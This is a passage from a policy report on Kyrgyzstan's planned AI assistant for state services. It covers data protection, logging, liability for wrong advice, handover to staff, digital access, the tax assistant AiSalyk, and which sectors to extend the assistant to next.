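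Kyzmat could also use a foreign model and have software in Kyrgyzstan remove personal details first. As an invented example, suppose 800 of 10,000 daily questions contain personal details and the software catches 95% of those. Forty questions a day, or 14,600 a year, would still go abroad with personal details in them. Real software may do worse with misspelled Kyrgyz names. The filter would reduce the harm, but Kyzmat would still need a legal ground for the transfers.

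Users' records are easier to keep in Kyrgyzstan than their questions. The foreign model can identify the service, and software in Kyrgyzstan can then read the user's records and adjust the document list, so the model never receives the records. This arrangement is defensible for an advisory assistant if its legal basis is sound. Kazakhstan has aimed for more with its National AI Platform, which Olzhbaekova reports is supposed to keep citizens' data within national systems.

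### What to log, and for how long

According to the slides, the Code requires a system's owner to record what the system does and be able to prove that its data processing is lawful. It also forbids excessive data collection. No retention period for conversations was found, so Kyzmat will probably have to choose one and justify it.

A technical log can record the time, the service the assistant identified, the versions of the model and the register entry, and whether staff took over. If it leaves out the user's words and identity, the log carries little risk, and Kyzmat could keep it for several years. Graders also need the users' words, with personal details removed.

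Complaints make it hard to decide how long to keep conversation logs, because people often discover a mistake late. Someone may get a wrong answer in March, apply in April and receive a refusal in May, by which time a log kept for 30 days would be gone. Keeping logs for six months would cover most such cases, but it would also mean storing many questions about illness, debt and divorce. Other parts of the state may want to read these. K-News reports that in July 2026 the president signed a law adapting the rules for investigative and counterintelligence work to the Code, including security services' access to mobile operators' databases. No source found shows that this law covers an app's conversations, but Kyzmat's lawyers should check.

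A signed receipt would avoid much of the problem. Whenever the assistant gives a document list, the app could save a receipt on the user's phone with the question, the answer, the time, the version of the register entry and Kyzmat's digital signature. Kyzmat could later confirm that the receipt is genuine without keeping the conversation. People who lose their phones would lose their receipts, so the app should offer to store a copy elsewhere.

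If conversations leak, Kyzmat has 72 hours from discovering the leak to notify the regulator. A contractor that handles the data has 48 hours to tell Kyzmat. If Kyzmat's 72 hours start only when it hears from the contractor, five days could pass between the contractor discovering the leak and Kyzmat notifying the regulator, so the contract should require the contractor to warn Kyzmat within a few hours.

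### Rules for AI systems

According to the slides, the Code lets anyone develop and use AI systems without restriction unless the system falls into a prohibited, high-risk or limited-transparency category. Limited-transparency systems, which clearly include the assistant, deal directly with people and must disclose that they use AI.

A Cabinet resolution also requires every owner of an AI system, including state bodies, to assess the system's safety at all stages of its life. 24.kg's *Cabinet approves requirements for safety and quality of AI systems* reports that the resolution takes effect 15 days after the Code, which would be 23 February 2026. Owners of high-risk systems must also set up risk management, publish technical documentation and meet standards for accuracy, explainability and human control.

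The owner decides whether its system is high-risk by asking whether the system increases the danger to life and health, constitutional rights, public safety, economic stability or the environment. Giving the wrong deadline for a disability payment could cause harm, even if an assistant that lists documents otherwise looks harmless by this test. Kyzmat could reasonably decide either way. It should publish its reasons, because it would be judging its own product and because outside evaluators would be entitled to see the test results if the system were high-risk.

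| Requirement or statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Binding |
| Assess the system's safety at every stage | Binding |
| Collect no more data than necessary | Binding |
| Record the system's actions | Binding |
| Let people demand human review of an automated decision | Binding, though an advisory assistant decides nothing |
| Publish test results and technical documentation | Binding for high-risk systems |
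| Test a new state service on the state's "service factory" and register it | Binding if the assistant counts as a state service |
| Develop home-grown AI for digital sovereignty | The president's policy aim |
| Do not let AI replace people in making decisions | Opinion of the speaker of parliament |

The speaker, Marlen Mamataliev, gave that opinion in October 2026, according to Kabar. That month Azattyk, Radio Free Europe's Kyrgyz service, reported that debate about regulating AI was growing in Kyrgyzstan, while Kazakhstan had already passed laws and created a ministry. No separate Kyrgyz AI bill was found. The president can approve special regimes that suspend some legal duties for an experiment, so an evaluator should ask whether the assistant operates under one.

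### A wrong certificate and a missed deadline

In a hypothetical case, Ainura, who lives in Naryn region, has to apply for a fictional family allowance by 31 March. The assistant tells her to bring a certificate showing how many people live at her address, but the office needs proof of where her child lives. She arrives on the last afternoon, and the clerk turns her away. She gets the right certificate on 1 April, and the office rejects her application as late.

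No source found names the body responsible for an AI assistant's mistakes. Kyzmat is the obvious candidate because it provides the assistant. If the register entry was wrong, the agency that approved it shares the blame. The company behind the language model would normally be responsible to Kyzmat under their contract, not directly to Ainura. She can't tell whether the assistant or the register was wrong, but an investigator can quickly find out by comparing the answer she received with the register entry in force that day.

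Under the procedure described in the slides, she can complain without identifying who was at fault. She complains through the official website or app to the regulator of the national digital ecosystem, the Code's name for the state's connected services and data. The regulator has three working days to forward the complaint to every supplier involved and 14 working days to examine it. If it finds a violation, it issues a binding order, and the supplier has five working days to fix the problem and inform her. She can then go to court where the supplier is based, which for Kyzmat presumably means a trip to Bishkek. If the three days for forwarding the complaint are part of the 14, the steps before court take up to 19 working days, or nearly four weeks.

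This regulator is harder to identify. The Code leaves the choice to the Cabinet. *Decree atlas*, an online list of Kyrgyz government acts, records that the Ministry of Digital Development was liquidated on 30 April 2026 and its functions transferred to the "Presidential Administration". The list is a weak source, because some of the decree subjects it gives are guesses, and the one for Decree No. 91 differs from the subject given in press reports. An abbreviation elsewhere in the list suggests that the "Presidential Administration" is the Presidential Affairs Office, which supervises Kyzmat. The slides also include running the state's apps among the regulator's tasks. Ainura's complaint could therefore go to the people responsible for the app, which would make the right to go to court more important than it first appears.

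Complaints about misuse of her data go elsewhere, to the State Agency for Personal Data Protection.

#### Whether the chat is official advice

An ordinary chat reply probably does not qualify as an official document. Under the Code, a digital document must identify its author and date and carry an electronic signature or another recognised form of certification. A reply is also not a decision on her application.

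Ainura could answer that she had no reason to doubt the instructions, because a state institution gave them to her in the state's own app after she had signed in. Officials at the land agency are personally responsible for giving applicants correct information, and the state arguably owes her no less care when software replaces the official. The sources found for this report don't show how a Kyrgyz court would weigh these arguments.

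Some governments try to settle who is responsible for errors by posting a notice. The U.S. Commerce Department warns users of its export chatbot that inaccurate advice would be no defence if they break export rules. Such a notice protects the agency and is fair to exporters who can afford a lawyer, but it is much less fair to someone who uses the Tunduk assistant because she cannot find the rule herself.

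Before launch, Kyzmat and the agencies could agree on a better rule: they would reopen an application when the applicant shows a genuine receipt containing a wrong answer from the assistant. This should add little work. If 10,000 people a year ask about services with strict deadlines, 3% get a wrong answer and one in ten of those misses the deadline, the agencies would have to reopen 30 cases a year. Where a law sets the deadline, however, an agreement between agencies may not be enough.

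#### Her proof and her first steps

Ainura should save the conversation at once, with the date visible, and print it. A screenshot is easy to forge, so a signed receipt would be much stronger evidence. She can also ask Kyzmat for its record, since the Code gives people a right of access to their personal data. That works only if Kyzmat still has the conversation and can link it to her. According to the slides, once a body has removed identifying details from data, anyone asserting rights over it must prove that it concerns them. Removing those details to protect privacy could therefore deprive her of her evidence, which is another reason to give users receipts.

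Courts may be another obstacle. According to the official explanatory note to the draft Code, Kyrgyz courts did not recognise digital evidence at the time. Kabar's *Digital Justice* (2025) reports that the president signed a law in November 2025 to bring digital technology into court procedure, but the report does not make clear how judges will treat a saved chat.

She should first submit the application with the right certificate, attach the conversation and ask the office in writing to accept the application late, without waiting for a decision on the complaint. A lawyer would naturally look for a rule on missed deadlines in Kyrgyzstan's 2015 law on administrative procedures. The order that ends the complaint procedure may correct the assistant for other users without restoring her allowance. The slides mention claims for losses, but she would have to show that the wrong answer caused hers.

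Sometimes a clerk will turn someone away even though the assistant's advice was correct. For example, an office might insist on paper when the digital version is valid, a habit the explanatory note also describes. The law now sets fines for refusing digital documents, up to 5,000 soms for companies, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan introduces fines for digital violations*. An investigator should therefore check what the clerk demanded before blaming the assistant.

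#### The Canadian comparison

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page that stated the opposite, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the reply. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

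The ruling does not settle Ainura's case. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts even in Canada. It rests on a common-law rule about careless statements, whereas Kyrgyz courts apply codes and statutes. It also concerned a company and a paying customer, whose loss could be compensated with money. Ainura's dispute is with the state, and she mainly wants her application reopened. Designers can still learn from the case that a link to the correct rule may not excuse a wrong answer above it.

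### When staff should take over

Handover means passing the user from the assistant to a member of staff. Kyzmat has not described any arrangement for it in the sources found. The rules below come from general engineering practice.

The assistant should transfer users to a staff member whenever they ask, without requiring a reason. It should also offer a transfer after two failed attempts, when the register has no current entry, or when a clerk has already rejected the papers the assistant listed. When a deadline is near, it should refer users to staff at a lower level of doubt. If Ainura had asked on 30 March, the assistant should have sent her to someone who could check the certificate that day, even if it had only slight doubt about it.

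Staff need to see the conversation in its original language, the service the assistant chose, the register entry it used and any deadline. Without these, users have to explain their problem again, and staff may repeat any mistake the assistant made. Staff do not need the user's whole record. The app should show users what it is about to pass on and let them remove details.

Kyzmat needs enough staff to take the conversations that the assistant hands over. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and hands over 3%. At six minutes each, those 300 cases take 30 hours, which is a day's work for five people who each spend six hours talking to users. If a change to pensions doubled the handover rate, Kyzmat would need ten people that week. At night the assistant should take the user's phone number and say when staff will call, without implying that someone is available now.

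Kyzmat should also count how many people who ask for help reach a staff member. A low handover rate may mean that the assistant answers well, or that users could not find the button.

### Who the assistant will reach

Official counts of internet users overstate access in Kyrgyzstan. A U.S. Commerce Department guide cites national statistics showing that active internet users rose from 5.02 million in 2018 to 7.47 million in 2024. But the country has only about 7.2 million inhabitants, so the figure must count something like subscriptions. The guide also describes underdeveloped infrastructure in remote and mountainous areas, and reports that over 90% of information and communication technology content is available only in Russian or English. In October 2025 the president ordered a pilot of satellite internet for places that ordinary networks do not reach.

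Besides connection problems, Olzhbaekova points to weak digital skills, the cost of access and a lack of support for people who cannot or do not want to move online. She says "Right to Health", a medical service in the app, covers over 5.2 million people, but this figure probably includes everyone whose records the service can show, many of whom may never have opened it.

Kyzmat scheduled help sessions at regional universities in Talas on 26 October 2026, Naryn on 28 October and Issyk-Kul on 30 October, according to Kabar. Practical help suits people with little digital experience better than a leaflet, but all three sessions were on weekdays, which is more convenient for students than for older farmers. The notice gave no attendance target and listed no sessions in the southern regions, though Kyzmat may have held some there at other times. No results from the sessions were found.

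There is a good case that an assistant would widen access. People could ask in Kyrgyz, including in places where most written guidance is in Russian. It could also save people wasted trips, which matters more to a family two hours from the nearest public service centre than to one in central Bishkek. A text answer of 1,000 Cyrillic letters takes about two kilobytes, so it can get through on a connection too slow for video. The app could also store the register for use without a signal. Entries for 300 services in two languages, at 5,000 letters each, would take about six megabytes.

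The opposing argument is that the assistant may widen the gap between applicants, because they need a phone, the app and a sign-in to use it. Suppose 70% of applicants use the assistant and their wasted trips fall from 20% to 10%, while the other 30% see no change. The overall rate would fall to 13%, but non-users would waste trips at twice the rate of users. If the state then cut counter staff because demand had fallen, non-users would be worse off than before. Kyrgyz language scores in current tests also suggest that rural Kyrgyz speakers could get the least reliable answers.

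If the assistant is available only in the app, the second case is more convincing on present evidence. Kyzmat could change that fairly cheaply by giving clerks the same assistant at the counter and letting people reach it through a staffed phone line. Relatives already help one another with phones, and the app should make this safe by answering general questions without a sign-in, so that a grandson does not need his grandmother's password. Public service centres would have to stay open to everyone else. The main figure to track is how often people who have never used the app still arrive at the centres with the wrong papers.

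## Extending AI assistants to other sectors

Kyrgyzstan already has one sector-specific assistant, the tax service's AiSalyk. The government's assistants for other sectors are still plans, and officials do not all name the same sectors.

### The sectors named so far

It is still unknown which sectors Kyzmat had in mind in November 2026. The most specific government list dates from 27 April 2026, when Azamat Zhamangulov, then minister of digital development, said that an "AI in every sector" programme would cover medicine, education and agriculture. He was speaking to his counterparts from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China, Russia and most of Central Asia. Kabar reports that he also promised that AI assistants would become personal assistants for every citizen, but it does not report that he promised a separate assistant for each of the three sectors.

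| Sector | Who named it | Responsible body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | State Tax Service, 2025 and 2026 | State Tax Service | Assistant in use |
| Medicine, education | Zhamangulov, April 2026; Adylbek Kasymaliev, undated | None named | Planned |
| Agriculture | Zhamangulov, April 2026 | None named | Planned |
| Industry | Kasymaliev, undated | None named | No assistant mentioned |
| "Other sectors" | Kyzmat, November 2026 | Kyzmat | Planned, sectors unknown |

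Kasymaliev, who chairs the Cabinet, went further than the minister. 24.kg's *Adylbek Kasymaliev at Digital Qazaqstan AI is already changing Kyrgyzstan* reports that he said AI is already coming into use in medicine, education, public administration and industry. He was talking about AI in general, which includes programs that read X-rays as well as assistants.

It is unclear who is now responsible for the minister's plan. If the online list of government acts is right, the president dissolved the ministry three days after the speech and moved its functions to the office that supervises Kyzmat. That would make it more likely that Kyzmat's "other sectors" are the minister's three, though the programme may also have lapsed with the ministry. The ministry's own goals for 2026 were broader and included more AI in state institutions and further redesign of services, according to Orlonskaya in *The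 Ministry of Digital Development will focus on AI*.

Some institutions have introduced AI assistants without waiting for a central plan. In July 2026 the Kyrgyz State Technical University became the first university in the country to launch its own, Vecherny Bishkek reports.

### AiSalyk from test to release

*Salyk* means "tax", and Salyk Service is the institution under the State Tax Service that develops the tax agency's digital services. Salyk Service has announced AiSalyk more than once, and each time the press reported that it had been launched or introduced.

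| Date | What users could do |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2025 | Try a test version on the messaging app Telegram |
| 23 to 25 September 2026 | Ask questions at any hour on the tax service's website or in their taxpayer account, where answers could draw on the company's own data |
| 24 November 2026 | Use the same two channels and get step-by-step explanations, tax rates and tax breaks, with links to the law |

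The 2025 launch was a public test. *Tax Service launches AI-powered virtual assistant Aisalyk* (Kutueva, 2025) reports that the tax service called itself the first body in the country to launch such an assistant, but the only version available was a bot named TestSalykBot. Salyk Service promised to add the assistant to the Salyk mobile app by the New Year. None of the 2026 reports mentions the app. If the assistant was released in the taxpayer account instead, it came almost nine months late.

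The September 2026 reports clearly concern the same project, because the name and developer are the same. In the November report, Abdyrazakova does not name the assistant that the tax service was showing to journalists at an open staff meeting. It is almost certainly AiSalyk, because she describes the same agency, the same two channels and the same kind of advice, and the tax service would be unlikely to add a second tax assistant to the same website two months later. None of the reports names the language model, so the software may have changed since the Telegram test.

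Searches found no figures for how many people use AiSalyk, how many questions it receives, how accurate it is or how well it works in Kyrgyz. The November demonstration covered two topics that the tax service may have chosen itself, and the report does not specify whether a tax specialist checked the answers. The tax service expects the assistant to reduce the number of routine questions its staff receive, according to Vecherny Bishkek. Its contact centre could check this by comparing the number of calls on routine topics with the same months a year earlier. Comparing with the previous month would be misleading because tax questions increase around filing dates.

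The most useful part of this history for Kyzmat is that AiSalyk took a year to go from a public test to a release, although it covers only one agency and one branch of law. The Tunduk app's assistant has to cover the rules of many agencies. Better language models may shorten the work, but they will not make those agencies approve their entries in the service register faster.

### Advice from a company's own records

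General tax advice can be based on published rules that anyone can read. In the taxpayer account, AiSalyk can also use what K-News calls the company's "available tax context", which could mean only the returns the company has filed, or also its invoices, payments and debts.

The tax service said in November that the assistant gives explanatory information and does not disclose tax secrets. This could mean that the assistant shows a company's data only to that company, which fits the September announcement, or that it never accesses such data. An evaluator could find out by signing in for a company with a known tax debt and asking how much the company owes.

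Suppose a simplified tax is open only to businesses with sales below 8 million soms a year (an invented limit). An assistant that gives only general advice would state the limit, and the owner would have to add up the sales. An assistant with access to the business's tax returns could see sales of 7.4 million soms from January to September, about 820,000 a month, and warn the owner that the business will probably pass the limit in October.

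The warning is much more useful than the rule, but it can be wrong for more reasons. The rule may be out of date, the records may include a sale the buyer later cancelled, or the assistant may apply the right rule to the wrong kind of income.

Such advice is also harder to test than answers to general questions, because the correct answer to "Can I stay on the simplified tax?" depends on who is asking. Testers need invented companies with known records, including one just below the limit, one just above it and one with a missing return. They should also test what happens when an accountant who works for twenty small firms asks about the wrong one. Starting each answer with the company's name would help users notice many of those mistakes.

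### Tools that help officials decide

The Kyrgyz state reports using AI mostly for tasks other than advising citizens. President Japarov listed several at the Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana, according to Akchabar. The AI-Küzöt platform looks for fraudulent transactions, analyses supply chains and gives each taxpayer a risk profile. Customs officials are getting software that extracts data from documents and classifies goods under the customs nomenclature. AI also monitors driving tests to prevent examiners from favouring anyone.

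In October 2024 the state enterprise Infocom was about to pilot a system that monitors staff at public service centres by analysing video of them, according to UzA's *Digitalization Minister on Kyrgyzstan's Key Achievements in AI Implementation*. The minister at the time, Nuria Kutnaeva, also described a chatbot that would answer citizens' common questions and route their requests to the right service. AKIpress' *Minister of Digital Development reveals AI models used and under development* (2024) dates her speech to 9 October, about two years before Kyzmat announced a similar idea. It would help Kyzmat to find out what became of that chatbot before building another.

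The important difference between tools for the public and tools for officials is who sees the output. A citizen who gets a wrong document list can check it against the official page, but a company with a wrong risk profile may learn of it only when an inspector arrives, if at all. The same model could serve either side. An importer can question a customs code that the model suggests to them, but if the model gives the code to a customs officer, the importer may simply get a bill.

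The most far-reaching plans are for taxation. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan to introduce artificial intelligence in tax administration* reports that the Cabinet told the tax service to build a system that lists companies for inspection "without human involvement". Salyk Service planned to build AI into audits during 2026, after adding a tool called "Kezet" in 2025, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan to implement artificial intelligence in tax audits in 2026*. "Kezet" is probably a misspelling of Küzöt, though no source confirms this.

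A system that detects most fraud can still flag mostly honest companies. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 companies are committing fraud, and the system flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. The list would contain 900 fraudulent companies and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of inspections would be of honest companies. An official who reviews the list before anyone acts on it can remove some of these. In October 2026, Piret Hirv of Estonia's e-Governance Academy argued for this kind of human oversight of AI, according to Kabar.

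AiSalyk and these audit tools belong to the same tax service. No source suggests that asking AiSalyk a question affects a company's risk profile, but a signed-in owner who wants to ask about unreported sales has good reason to wonder whether it does. The tax service should adopt and publish a rule that keeps AiSalyk conversations out of its risk analysis. Otherwise the people who most need advice on correcting a mistake may avoid asking for it.

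### One assistant or several

A single assistant is easiest for the user, who does not have to know which agency handles a problem. It also gives the builders one log and one test set. But its team would have to understand tax law, school enrolment and livestock rules equally well, and a bad change to the language model would affect every sector at once.

Separate assistants let each agency use its own expertise. Uzbekistan's tax committee runs its own assistant in its tax app, and dgov.uz's *DavrOn* lists the rapid adoption of changes in the law among its advantages. However, separate assistants are harder to use for people who do not know which one to ask. They can also contradict one another, and the number of pairs to check rises from one with two assistants to 45 with ten.

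Kazakhstan has combined the two approaches. It moved its agencies from separate systems to a common development platform in April 2026, according to PrimeMinister.kz, and eGov GPT gives citizens a single place to ask questions. The digital ministry planned specialised agents, including legal and tax consultants, El.kz reports. Businesses still have their own app, eGov Business, where they can register, open a bank account and get licences, according to Tastanova.

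Choosing a single assistant would now mean closing AiSalyk and wasting a year of the tax service's work. A better design would keep separate assistants, all using one service register, with the Tunduk app as the shared entry point. The app's assistant would identify what the person needs, answer simple questions and pass tax questions to AiSalyk. It would not need access to tax records, which could stay with the tax service.

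The extra step of choosing an assistant adds another source of error. If the entry point picks the right assistant 95% of the time and that assistant is right 93% of the time, only about 88% of users get a correct answer on the first try. The entry point should show users which assistant it is sending their question to and let them choose a different one.

A reasonable objection to the shared register is that both assistants will repeat any mistake in it, whereas a disagreement between assistants working from separate texts can reveal that one is wrong. The shared register is still better for users, who cannot be expected to ask every question twice, but it makes checking each entry more important.

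### Opening a sewing workshop

Someone opening a small sewing workshop as a sole trader needs to register and to know which taxes to pay. The tax service's November demonstration covered both topics. The Tunduk app's assistant will presumably cover registration too, so the two tools may overlap there from the first day.

The answers below are also invented, but each pair could arise from an ordinary gap between two assistants.

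| Her question | Tunduk app's assistant | AiSalyk | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents do I bring? | None, because the office can look them up | A copy of your passport and proof of address | AiSalyk has an old list |
| Can I start work now? | Yes, your registration is complete | Choose a tax regime first | Each covers only its own agency's steps |
| Which activity do I register? | Clothing sales | Clothing production, if you want the tax break | Only AiSalyk knows that the choice affects tax |

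The first contradiction could come from a real change in the rules. Akchabar reports that state and municipal bodies were to stop asking people for documents already in state databases from 1 June 2025. If one assistant's texts predate the change, Gulnara may spend a morning collecting papers that officials are no longer allowed to request. A shared, dated entry would fix this.

A shared entry for registration would not settle the second question, because both answers are correct but incomplete. The register needs an entry for the whole task, "opening a business as a sole trader", that lists the steps in order and names the agency responsible for each. Neither assistant should then tell her she can start work until it has shown her every step she must complete first.

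The third contradiction could cost her the most. She told the first assistant that she wanted to make and sell dresses, and it focused on the selling. If the tax break covers only producers, she could lose it because of a choice that looked like a formality. She could discover the problem by asking AiSalyk afterwards, but by then she would have to correct her registration. The entry for choosing an activity should therefore warn her that the choice can affect tax, and include a link that passes her question to AiSalyk before she submits anything.

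The app should pass on the facts along with her question, as in a handover to staff. An example is "sole trader, makes dresses, sells them herself, not yet registered". The app should let her correct these facts before it passes them on.

The nightly check against the register could also compare the two assistants' answers with each other. If each assistant is right 93% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will be wrong on about one question in seven. When the answers differ, software should withdraw both answers and refer Gulnara to the agency responsible for the rule until an official has resolved the difference.

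### Which sector should come next

It is tempting to start with the sector that gets the most questions. Whether an assistant does more good than harm, however, depends first on how often it is right and how much a mistake costs. Let *b* be the hours a right answer saves, *c* the hours a wrong one costs, *p* the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions. The net saving is:

n × (p × b − (1 − p) × c)

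The assistant breaks even when p = c ÷ (b + c), where p is the share of answers that are right, b is the time a right answer saves, and c is the time a wrong answer wastes. If a right answer saves one hour and a wrong one leads to a wasted four-hour trip, the assistant has to be right at least 80% of the time. If a wrong answer leads to a missed deadline that is as bad as losing 40 hours, it has to be right almost 98% of the time. Demand doesn't change the break-even point, but it multiplies the gain or loss, so a popular assistant below that point does more harm than an unpopular one.

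Kyzmat should therefore first consider how much harm an error could do in each sector. Next, it should consider whether the sector has stable rules and good records, because these largely determine how accurate the assistant can be. It should then choose among the remaining sectors by demand. We found no demand figures by sector, so the order below is a judgement that better data could change.

| Order | Sector and first services | Cost of an error | Rules | Records | Demand |
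|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business registration and basic tax questions | A fine or a lost tax break, often correctable | Change often, but the tax service records their validity dates | Tax returns are already digital | Steady, with peaks at filing dates |
| 2 | School enrolment | A lost place at the preferred school | Mostly fixed for a school year | Depend on correct home addresses | Very high for a few weeks |
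| 3 | Livestock records and farm support | A missed payment or season | Support schemes may change yearly | Herd counts date quickly | Seasonal and rural |
| 4 | Clinic registration and appointments | From a wasted trip to harm to a patient | Fairly stable for paperwork | Probably uneven between clinics | High all year |

Business comes first mainly because AiSalyk already exists. Connecting it to the Tunduk app would test the shared register and the entry point with one partner before Kyzmat has to manage four partners. The tax service's Salyk Kenesh database also supplies dated rules, and no source shows an equivalent for the other three sectors.

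Education and agriculture are almost equally good candidates for an assistant. Enrolment questions arrive in a short season, which leaves most of the year to prepare the entries, but a mistake found in the second week will already have reached many parents. An agricultural assistant could help people who live far from any office, as long as it works in spoken Kyrgyz and on weak connections. If Kyzmat can meet those conditions early, agriculture could reasonably come before education.

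Medicine comes last because people will ask about more than paperwork. Someone who asks how to register with a clinic may go on to ask whether a child's fever can wait until Monday. The assistant should respond with the emergency number and a way to reach a medical worker, and it should pass a separate test on such questions before release. Clinical tools are a different project, such as the "AI Therapist" that El.kz reports Kazakhstan is piloting in 38 clinics. The name probably refers to a general practitioner (*terapevt* in Russian). Good results there would be weak evidence about how well an assistant explains booking an appointment.

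Kyzmat can use its first assistant to collect the missing demand figures. People will ask it about schools, cattle and doctors whether or not it covers them, and a weekly count of those questions by topic and language would show which sector they expect next. The count will miss people who do not use the app, but the questions clerks collect for the test set could partly make up for this.
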